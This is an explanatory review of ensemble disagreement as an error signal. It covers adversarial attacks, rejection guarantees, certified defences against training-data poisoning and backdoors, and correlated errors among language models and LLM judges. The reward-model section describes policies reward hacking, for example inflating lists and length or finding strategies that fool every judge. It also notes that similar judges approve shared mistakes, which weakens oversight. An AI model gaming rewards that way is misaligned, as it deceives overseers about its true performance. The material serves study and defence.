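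One of five further attacks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than AutoAttack did, to 42.0% for AdvEOAP and 40.8% for AdvADP, a gap of only 1.2 points. After the experience with "Ensemble everything everywhere", it would be sensible to treat all these figures as upper limits until other researchers have designed attacks specifically for AdvEOAP.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews defences and describes adversarial training as still robust in tests. But adversarial training is hard to use on large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and doesn't protect against kinds of change that the training left out. The theorems about robust bagging likewise assume that the defender knows which changes to expect and trains every member against them.

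Guo and colleagues found that members trained with the diversity term chose a wider range of wrong labels when an attack misled them. This disagreement might be a useful warning. But they scored only the ensemble's label, so their results don't show how many altered images a rejection rule would catch, or whether an attacker could make the members agree again.

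## What can be proved about rejecting inputs on disagreement?

Experiments show only whether an ensemble withstood the attacks that were tried, while a proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions. Theorists have proved that rejection can limit errors both on ordinary inputs and on test inputs that an attacker chooses freely. They have also proved that the result of a vote stays the same despite some corruption of the training data if the margin is wide enough. These proofs rest on different assumptions. Another theorem implies that detecting slightly altered inputs is unlikely to be an easy alternative to classifying them correctly.

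### Errors on which both members agree

Suppose two spam filters learn from separate sets of m emails, and the system rejects any email on which they disagree. With two labels, a wrong answer gets past this check only if both filters are wrong. The joint-error bound behind the majority-of-three theorem limits how often that happens. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved that the expected share of ordinary inputs on which two such members both err is at most

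62,400 × (d + 1)/m,

where d is the VC dimension. The filters disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the false alarm rate is at most the sum of their error rates.

With d = 10 and m = 1 million emails per filter, and ignoring constants, the bound on unflagged errors is about one email in 100,000. The bound for a single filter is about one in 9,000, because it has an extra logarithmic factor. In the worst case, checking for agreement improves the bound only by that factor. No proof can do much better in general, because if joint errors were always much rarer than d/m, a majority vote of three filters would beat the known lower limit on error that applies to every learning method.

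The actual constant is too large for the bound to be practical, as in the majority-of-three theorem. With d = 10, each filter would need about 69 million emails before the bound fell below 1%.

Like that theorem, the bound assumes that the class contains a perfect classifier and that the members fit separate training sets without error. Bagged members don't meet these conditions, and neither do dollar-sign stumps. Two stumps trained on separate sets of emails would probably use almost the same test, so they would hardly ever disagree, even though each would be wrong on about 21% of emails.

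The bound's main limitation is that it is an average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If both filters are wrong on one ordinary email in 100,000, a spammer who finds such an email can send it 100,000 times. The bound still holds for the original distribution, but the mail that arrives no longer comes from it.

### Rejecting arbitrary test inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) found a way to limit errors even on inputs like these. In their model, called PQ learning, labelled training examples come from a distribution P and test inputs come from any distribution Q. The learner also sees a batch of unlabelled test inputs, then outputs a classifier and a rule for which inputs to reject. The aim is to make few errors on accepted inputs from Q while rejecting few inputs from P.

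Rejections are counted on P because no method can promise to accept most of Q. If all the test emails are in Finnish, the filter should perhaps reject them all. The rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which measures how much of Q doesn't overlap with P. If 30% of the incoming mail switches to Finnish, the filter may reject that 30% on top of its usual false alarms.

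Their algorithm, Rejectron, searches for disagreement instead of waiting for it to arise by chance.

1. Train a classifier h that makes no mistakes on the training data.
2. Find another classifier c in the same class that agrees with h on all the training data but contradicts it on as many of the still-accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If c contradicts h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

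Suppose each filter in the class flags an email if its share of dollar signs is above some threshold. In the training set, every genuine email has a share below 0.05% and every spam email has one above 0.20%. The algorithm picks a threshold of 0.10% for h. Of 1,000 test emails, 300 have shares between 0.10% and 0.20%, and 40 have shares between 0.05% and 0.10%. Let ε be 1%, or 10 emails. A filter with a threshold of 0.20% fits the training data equally well but disagrees with h on the 300 emails, so Rejectron rejects that range. A filter with a threshold of 0.05% then disagrees with h on the other 40, so Rejectron rejects those too. If the lower range had contained only 8 emails, Rejectron would have accepted them and risked at most 8 errors.

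Few errors remain because the true classifier agrees with h on all the training data, which makes it one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs that Rejectron still accepts, the true classifier would disagree with h on all of those errors, and the algorithm would not have stopped. False alarms are rare because Rejectron never rejects a training example. By the usual argument about consistent classifiers, a rule that rejects none of n training examples rejects few new ones from the same source.

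With n training examples and n test inputs, both the share of errors and the false alarm rate are at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 10, a million examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 2%. A user who wants at most 1% errors can have that too, but the limit on false alarms then rises to about 4%. The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the training data, the true classifier, h and the algorithm, and who replaces any of the test inputs with anything at all.

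These rates are worse than the d/n of ordinary learning, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the square root is unavoidable for some classes. To reduce the error and false alarm rates to ε, a learner needs on the order of d/ε² training examples and as many test inputs. If labels are noisy, so that even the best classifier is wrong on 2% of both training and test inputs, no method can guarantee that both rates will be below 5%.

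The unlabelled test inputs are essential because a rule fixed in advance must accept most ordinary emails, so it will usually accept some that h mislabels, and an attacker can send one of those repeatedly. Only the batch shows that a normal-looking email has become suspiciously common. A stricter rule could reject every input on which any two consistent classifiers differ. It would never make an error, but even for a class as simple as rectangles it can require exponentially many examples to keep rejections rare.

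Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated the repetition attack on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, the attacker took one image that a classifier got wrong and made 3,000 near-copies, each with a single pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to reject inputs it is unsure of, had a reported error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% in the adversarial test. A simpler method related to Rejectron trained one classifier to tell training images from test images and rejected those that were clearly test images. At a suitable threshold, it kept both errors and false alarms low. That threshold was chosen using the results, so the experiment demonstrates the idea but doesn't measure how well it would work in use.

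### The cost of searching for disagreement

Rejectron needs at most 1/ε rounds, each of which is one training run. In each round, the algorithm labels the training examples with h's predictions and repeats them many times, adds the test inputs it has not yet rejected with the opposite of h's predictions, and looks for the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the combined data. The proof requires finding the true minimum, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes of classifiers. A practical version therefore has to approximate the minimum, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

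The difficulty extends beyond Rejectron. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) later showed that PQ learning without assumptions about P is computationally equivalent to reliable learning, in which avoiding one kind of error, such as a false positive, takes priority over everything else. An efficient PQ learning method for rules that flag an email only if it has every feature on a list would also give an efficient way to learn rules that flag an email if it has every feature on any one of several lists. Learning the second kind of rule efficiently is a famous open problem, which most researchers believe is intractable.

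In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that accepting or rejecting whole batches is in general no easier than deciding on each input, because any efficient method for batches can be turned into one for single inputs. When a batch method rejects, it has distinguished test data from training data, and from this they extract a rule that does so for a single input slightly better than chance. Boosting can strengthen such a rule, but AdaBoost doesn't work here because it reweights the data, and if the batch method accepts the reweighted batch, its classifier may be wrong on the original one. Klivans and colleagues instead use a branching form of boosting, which divides the inputs into regions. The system rejects regions that contain almost only test inputs, and uses the batch method's classifier in regions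 that the method accepts.

Efficient methods exist under stronger assumptions. Klivans and colleagues give one for learning linear classifiers when the learner can get the correct label of any input it chooses before it sees the test set. For a spam filter, people would have to label invented emails. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. Its method looks for simple functions of the features that are much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs, and rejects the test inputs responsible. It runs in polynomial time for combinations of a fixed number of linear classifiers. Real email is not Gaussian, so neither result gives a practical spam filter a guarantee.

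### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A model from 2023 doesn't require a batch of test inputs. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an attacker may supply most or all of them. The learner predicts or abstains on each one, then sees the correct label. Every wrong prediction counts against it, but abstentions count only on ordinary inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and receives the correct answer soon afterwards, whether or not it made a prediction.

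If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, Blanchard and colleagues' method makes at most 480 mistakes and on average at most two false abstentions among a million inputs with d = 10, even if the attacker reacts to its decisions. The method tracks how much freedom remains among the classifiers that fit what it has learned from its mistakes. For each new input, it calculates how much freedom each of the two labels would leave. If both would leave more than three-quarters of the current freedom, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves more, so a mistake removes at least a quarter of the freedom, which can't happen many times. False abstentions are rare because an ordinary input rarely leaves more than three-quarters under both labels.

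A learner that doesn't know the distribution does much worse. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that even with d = 1, the total number of mistakes and false abstentions over T inputs can grow at least in proportion to √T, which is 1,000 for a million inputs. Their attacker divides the sequence into about √T blocks, only one of which is ordinary, and the learner can't tell which. On most inputs, an abstention has about a 1/√T chance of being false, and a prediction has about the same chance of being wrong.

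Yu and Blanchard's *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension, with errors of both kinds growing roughly as T^(3/4). In November, Blanchard and colleagues reduced the total number of errors to the order of √(dT) and proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constants, √(dT) is about 3,200 for a million inputs and a VC dimension of 10.

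These two results assume that the attacker fixes the injected inputs in advance. The known guarantees against attackers who react require the class to have extra structure. For linear classifiers with p features, the bound on false abstentions has a factor of p⁵. With ten features and a million inputs, the bound exceeds a million, so it guarantees nothing. All the guarantees also require correct labels, but a spam filter's users may never report its mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues show, however, that the filter doesn't need labels for the emails it rejects.

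### Votes that survive corrupted training data

An attacker may also be able to add examples to the training set, which is called poisoning. Rejectron tolerates any number of added examples as long as their labels are correct. If the labels can be wrong, an ensemble can limit the damage by controlling how many members train on each example.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate blocks and trains one ensemble member on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a block by its content, so adding or deleting one example doesn't move the others. An attacker who adds or deletes one example can therefore change at most one vote, whatever the example contains.

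Suppose 100 members classify an email, and 70 vote for spam, 20 for genuine and 10 for advertising. In the worst case, the attacker switches every vote they control from spam to genuine.

| Votes changed | Spam | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 |
| 24 | 46 | 44 |
| 25 | 45 | 45 |

Each changed vote narrows the gap by two, so adding or deleting up to 24 emails cannot change the prediction. If ties count as spam, the limit is 25. Altering an existing email counts as a deletion and an addition, which may affect two blocks, so the guarantee covers only 12 alterations.

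An operator who fears up to ten poisoned training emails can reject any message whose top two labels are 20 votes apart or less. Ten additions or deletions then can't have changed the winning label on any accepted message. That label may still be wrong, because all 70 members may share an ordinary mistake or a spammer may have altered the message to fool them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the method also protects against backdoors, in which a pattern added to the test input triggers an error, provided the pattern has no effect without poisoned training data.

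Levine and Feizi guaranteed that predictions for at least half of the test images would not change if more than 500 images were added to the training set for handwritten digits, but only nine for CIFAR-10. To withstand 500 additions, the leading class must be ahead by about 1,000 votes, which requires at least 1,000 members. With 60,000 training digits, each member learns from 60 images or fewer. That is enough for digits, but CIFAR-10's small photographs require many more images per member, so the ensemble has fewer members and smaller voting gaps.

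*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains better guarantees by assigning each training example to several members according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If so, training members on separate blocks is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the base learner uses data as efficiently as possible.

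Bagging can support this argument if its resamples are much smaller than usual. A full-size resample includes any given example with probability 63%, so one poisoned email would be in the training data of about 63 of 100 members, more than enough to overturn a vote of 70 to 20. If each resample instead contains 1% as many examples as the training set, the email would be in the training data of about one member in 100. The exact number varies by chance, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

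Boosting doesn't readily allow the same count, because a poisoned email that changes the first member also changes the example weights, which can change every later vote. A defender can still train a complete boosted model on each block and let the models vote, so that one poisoned email spoils at most one model.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejecting slightly altered test inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly, even though a system that rejects only has to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a detector labels an image x correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects it. We can then build a classifier that never rejects and is right on every version within ε/2.

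The classifier first runs the detector on an altered image z within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts z, the detector's label is right. If it rejects z, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for that image is also right.

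The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier robust up to ε/2 gives a detector robust up to ε, if the detector rejects any input near which the classifier's label changes.

An ensemble that rejects on disagreement is a detector of this kind, so the theorem can be used to check claims about it. Suppose an ensemble is said to reject or correctly label 90% of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker can change each pixel by 3%. This would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy against changes of 1.5%, but the best in Tramèr's comparison had about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The results for feature squeezing, which He and colleagues had already broken, implied 67% accuracy on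 ImageNet, where the best classifier had 54%. Another detector was supposed to resist changes larger than the average distance from a handwritten digit to the nearest digit of a different class, which would allow an attacker to replace the digit with a different one.

The classifier that Tramèr constructs from a detector has to search all nearby images, which is intractable for a neural network, so a good detector doesn't provide a usable classifier. The construction needs no extra training data, however, and Tramèr argues that robustness seems to be limited more by data than by computation. A breakthrough in detection would then be as surprising as one in classification, but this is a judgement and not part of the proof. The proof also involves a factor of two, so a system that can reject inputs may be able to withstand changes twice as large as one that can't. Results for defences with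 mathematical guarantees fit this well. On CIFAR-10, a detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 3%, and a classifier had 39% for changes half that size.

The proof also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, and the usual way of measuring stickers placed on part of an image doesn't. The theorem doesn't apply to the Finnish email either, because that email isn't a slightly altered version of any ordinary one. Finally, the theorem assumes that the detector's rule is fixed before the attack. Rejectron chooses what to reject after receiving the test inputs, so the theorem doesn't limit what it can do.

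## Does disagreement between language models reveal their errors?

Language models make mistakes on ordinary questions, with no attacker involved, and the person asking often can't tell. Comparing several answers might expose some of these mistakes. The answers can come from one model asked repeatedly, from copies of a model trained from different random starts, or from models built by different developers.

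Suppose we ask a language model what year a bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1932. A model that is guessing will tend to give a different year each time, so asking repeatedly exposes the guess. A model that learned 1934 through an accident of training will keep answering 1934, but a copy trained from another random start may not. If most of the training text gives 1934, all the copies will probably repeat it, and only a model trained on different text is likely to differ. If the error is common in every developer's data, all the models will agree on it.

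### Repeated answers from one model

Models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get several answers. Counting distinct wordings would exaggerate the variety, because "1932" and "It opened in 1932" mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures the spread of meanings in three steps.

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
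2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Add up the probability of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy over the groups.

A simple version of step 3 counts how many answers share each meaning. If six of ten answers mean 1932, three mean 1934 and one means 1936, the semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. If all ten mean the same year, the entropy is zero, even if the wording varies or the year is wrong.

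In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four models questions from a science quiz (SciQ) and a trivia quiz (TriviaQA). They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the model's main answer. Semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. The second result follows almost by definition, since an answer that never varies gets the lowest possible entropy. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Sampling therefore exposes a smaller share of errors as models grow.

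Later studies found many wrong answers with high agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 sampled answers to hard science and mathematics questions. In one set of results on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the models were highly self-consistent on 77% of entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of false answers with high agreement ranged from 16% to 77%, depending on the model. An agreement threshold chosen for one model may therefore work badly for another.

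A model's word probabilities can signal an error even when its sampled answers agree. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers that a model gave with at least 95% confidence. Agreement among ten samples predicted errors little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52 for two models. The entropy of the final layer's probabilities did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, because even a confident model assigns a little probability to other words.

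### Reward models with different random starts

A deep ensemble of language models needs several complete training runs, so few researchers have built one. The best evidence comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The developer adjusts the language model to get higher scores, so it may learn to exploit the reward model's errors by giving answers that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen without anyone intending an attack.

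Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five copies of a model from scratch, with different random seeds for the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then trained each copy five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when two reward models from different copies each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Disagreement also grew as training moved the language model away from its original behaviour, so it tended to mark answers that the reward models weren't competent to judge.

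Averaging five reward models made use of these differences. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, the researchers used the reward model to choose among several candidate summaries, then measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original language model. The rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five built on the same copy, and 90% with five built on different copies. Varying the models from the start of training therefore helped more than varying them only at the end.

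Some reward hacks received high scores from every member of the ensemble, so a penalty for disagreement can't prevent them. About 8% of the answers that people preferred in the training data were in list format, but about half of the assistant's answers were lists after training against the ensemble. Summaries became twice as long when the ensemble rewarded general quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which reduced the chance of getting a number wrong.

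Later work supports this explanation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if n reward models have unbiased, independent errors, training against their average approaches the ideal result at a rate of 1/√n. Going from 5 reward models to 20 would roughly halve the shortfall. If the models share a bias, training approaches the result that best suits the biased average, and adding more of them doesn't help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged another model's answers to school mathematics problems. Using several judges made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model being trained had found strategies that worked on all the judges, much as an altered image can fool several networks.

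Ensembles that need less computation also produce disagreement. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten scoring layers to one shared network and found that their scores for the same answers differed meaningfully. But because these members share almost everything they have learned, they are even more likely to make the same errors as one another than the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles are.

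### Using a second developer's model as a check

Models from different developers differ in their training data as well as their random starts. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A second model could therefore expose many mistakes that repeated sampling of one model can't.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned disagreement between models into a score. They calculate how similar a model's answers are in meaning, on average, to one another and to answers from other models. One minus the first average is the model's own spread, and one minus the second is the total uncertainty. The disagreement score is the total uncertainty minus the model's own spread. Suppose a model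 says 1934 every time, while three of four other models say 1932 and the fourth says 1934. If answers with the same year have a similarity of 1 and others 0, the model's own spread is 0 and the total uncertainty is 0.75, so the disagreement score is 0.75.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summarising, with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. To keep the computation equal, they compared ten samples from one model with two from each of the five. Tan and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to recognise errors from a model's internal activations, then added to its input the activations of a second model as it read the same answer. The first three rows of the table show Hamidieh and colleagues' AUROCs, and the last two show Tan and colleagues'.

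| Model checked | Test | Without a second model | With one or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | average over the tasks | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SimpleQA | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | self-consistent errors, SciQ | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | self-consistent errors, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The baseline for Mistral is the strongest of about a dozen existing scores, while for GPT-4o and Claude it is only the spread of each model's own answers. Tan and colleagues trained their classifiers on one quiz and tested them on the other.

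The gains are smaller when measured by accuracy. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, a system that withheld the most doubtful 20% of answers got 69.2% of the rest right when it used total uncertainty, compared with 66.2% when it used the model's own spread. Disagreement between models worked poorly by itself on some tasks. On TriviaQA, for example, withholding the same share of answers gave an accuracy of 61.8% with disagreement alone, compared with 69.0% with the model's own spread.

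Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement reveals errors best when models that are right give the same answer and models that are wrong give different ones. Similarly, Breiman's forests were accurate because their wrong votes were scattered over many labels. Disagreement is a poorer sign of error in summarising, because two models can write different summaries of an article that are both good.

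Some of the benefit of a second model may come from its ability rather than its independence. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, Tan and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.825 without a second model. Adding the activations of a small Llama model raised it to 0.845, and using a much larger Llama raised it to 0.879. But using a large Qwen model, from the same developer as the model being checked, also raised it to 0.869.

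*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a quicker method, in which the second model scores the first model's answer instead of generating its own. The score measures how improbable the words are under the second model. If the first model confidently answers "1942" and the second gives that word a low probability, the answer is probably worth checking.

Methods that rely on disagreement give no warning when the models agree. *DiscoUQ* (2026) combined the votes of five language-model agents on four question sets. The entropy of the vote had an average AUROC of 0.77 for telling wrong answers from right ones. Unanimous votes all have the same entropy, so among them the AUROC was 0.5. A method that also used the agents' stated confidence and the structure of their arguments reached only 0.59 on unanimous votes in one of the question sets. *Beyond Leaderboards*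 (2026) reports that a second model, which the developers had tried only to reduce costs, exposed a faulty translation that their system had accepted. Agreement between the models would have been weak evidence that the translation was right, because models share training data.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models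 that had neither in common.

Random picking is too low a baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that get it wrong choose them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. Two models that both get it wrong, choosing independently, would then agree 66% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore estimates chance agreement separately for each question, from the wrong answers of all the other models. That correction is right for finding unusually similar pairs, but for someone who relies on agreement, a tempting wrong answer is just as dangerous as a shared quirk of training.

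Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct, so near-unanimous agreement against the key was a good way to find faulty questions. But every model missed the same 160 questions, and the key was right for most of them.

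Recent tests on specialised subjects also found that models' errors cluster strongly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so when the majority was wrong, at least one model gave the correct answer about nine-tenths of the time. A rule that flags any dissent would have caught most of the majority's errors, though probably with many false alarms.

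*ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven leading systems 32 difficult medical cases based on real patients. In 11 of the cases, all seven systems failed. Most of the systems chose the same wrong option on nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, which were not necessarily the 11 that all seven failed. No system expressed doubt or declined to answer on any case it failed.

### Subtracting the agreement that accuracy explains

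Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. To compare models fairly, researchers subtract this expected agreement. If two models have accuracies a and b, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over k wrong options, they should agree on a share of questions equal to

E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/k.

If they actually agree on a share O, the adjusted similarity is

(O − E)/(1 − E).

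The measure is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models would and 1 if they always agree. In the table, both pairs of models agree on 90% of questions with three wrong options, but that agreement means something different for each pair.

| Accuracy of both models | Expected agreement | Actual agreement | Adjusted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 90% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 81.3% | 90% | 0.46 |

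Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a version of this measure that includes the probability each model gives to every option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The adjusted similarity rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks. They don't know why, but the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Because the formula assumes that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, tempting wrong options probably account for part of the similarity.

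Similarity also matters when one model grades another, because a judge that shares a model's mistakes will tend to approve them. Goel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to judge free-text answers without an answer key. It rated 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, with 51% right against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

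### What correlation costs

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how many errors a second model can expose. Suppose two models judge whether claims are true, and they wrongly accept shares p and q of the false ones. If the correlation between their errors is r, they both accept a share

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

of the false claims. With p = 10%, q = 5% and no correlation, this is 0.5%, so disagreement exposes 90% of the more accurate model's errors. With a correlation of 0.3, the share rises to 2.5%, and disagreement exposes only about half.

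The experiments used 15 models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. With one method of reading the models' internal activations, choosing two models from different families reduced the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the two models therefore mattered at least as much as their family.

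Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without knowing the correct answers, that models agree on some false claims. They asked the models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and these contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. The check can't find an error if the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

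The variance formula for bagging shows what correlation costs a larger panel. A panel of n members whose errors have an average correlation r has the same variance as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent members. This number can't exceed 1/r, however large the panel is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine models that judged the relationship between sentences, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked product descriptions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did the same for rough numerical estimates.

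| Panel | Average correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 30 estimates from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 30 estimates from one model | – | 1.1 to 1.3 |

The last two rows show that asking different models gave more independent evidence than asking one model again, but not much more. The nine-judge panel did no better than its best member on two of three data sets and was only 0.2 percentage points better on the third. However, the 21-judge panel beat all its members, so a panel can be worth using even if most of its votes are redundant.

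An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that on open-ended mathematics and programming problems, all the models in a group failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as expected from the correlation between pairs. When every model is wrong, no vote can give the right answer, although the models may still give different wrong answers.

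Choosing a more varied panel can reduce errors. Tieman and Markou compared how 38 models write by compressing their answers to 100 unrelated prompts. If two models' answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, the models share a lot of structure. Panels of five models chosen to have little shared structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels. This improvement is useful but leaves most shared errors in place.

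### The same problem in programs written by people

Engineers hoped for independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and comparing the outputs or taking a vote among them catches mistakes. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

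Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with one another. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests before being run on the same million random inputs as the others.

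Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of them.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't reliable with limited numerical precision. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others,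 so people working separately make similar mistakes there.

Comparing the programs' outputs would have caught some of the joint failures. Each program produced 241 results per input, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of them was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same input with different outputs. The programs were also short, and they all solved the same problem. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. They had concluded only that the technique might be less reliable than it would be if programs failed independently, not that it was useless.

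The other objection to writing a program many times was cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people have begun to experiment with them. But versions all written by one model are repeated samples from that model. If it treats only an angle of zero as making a straight line, every version may contain the same fault.
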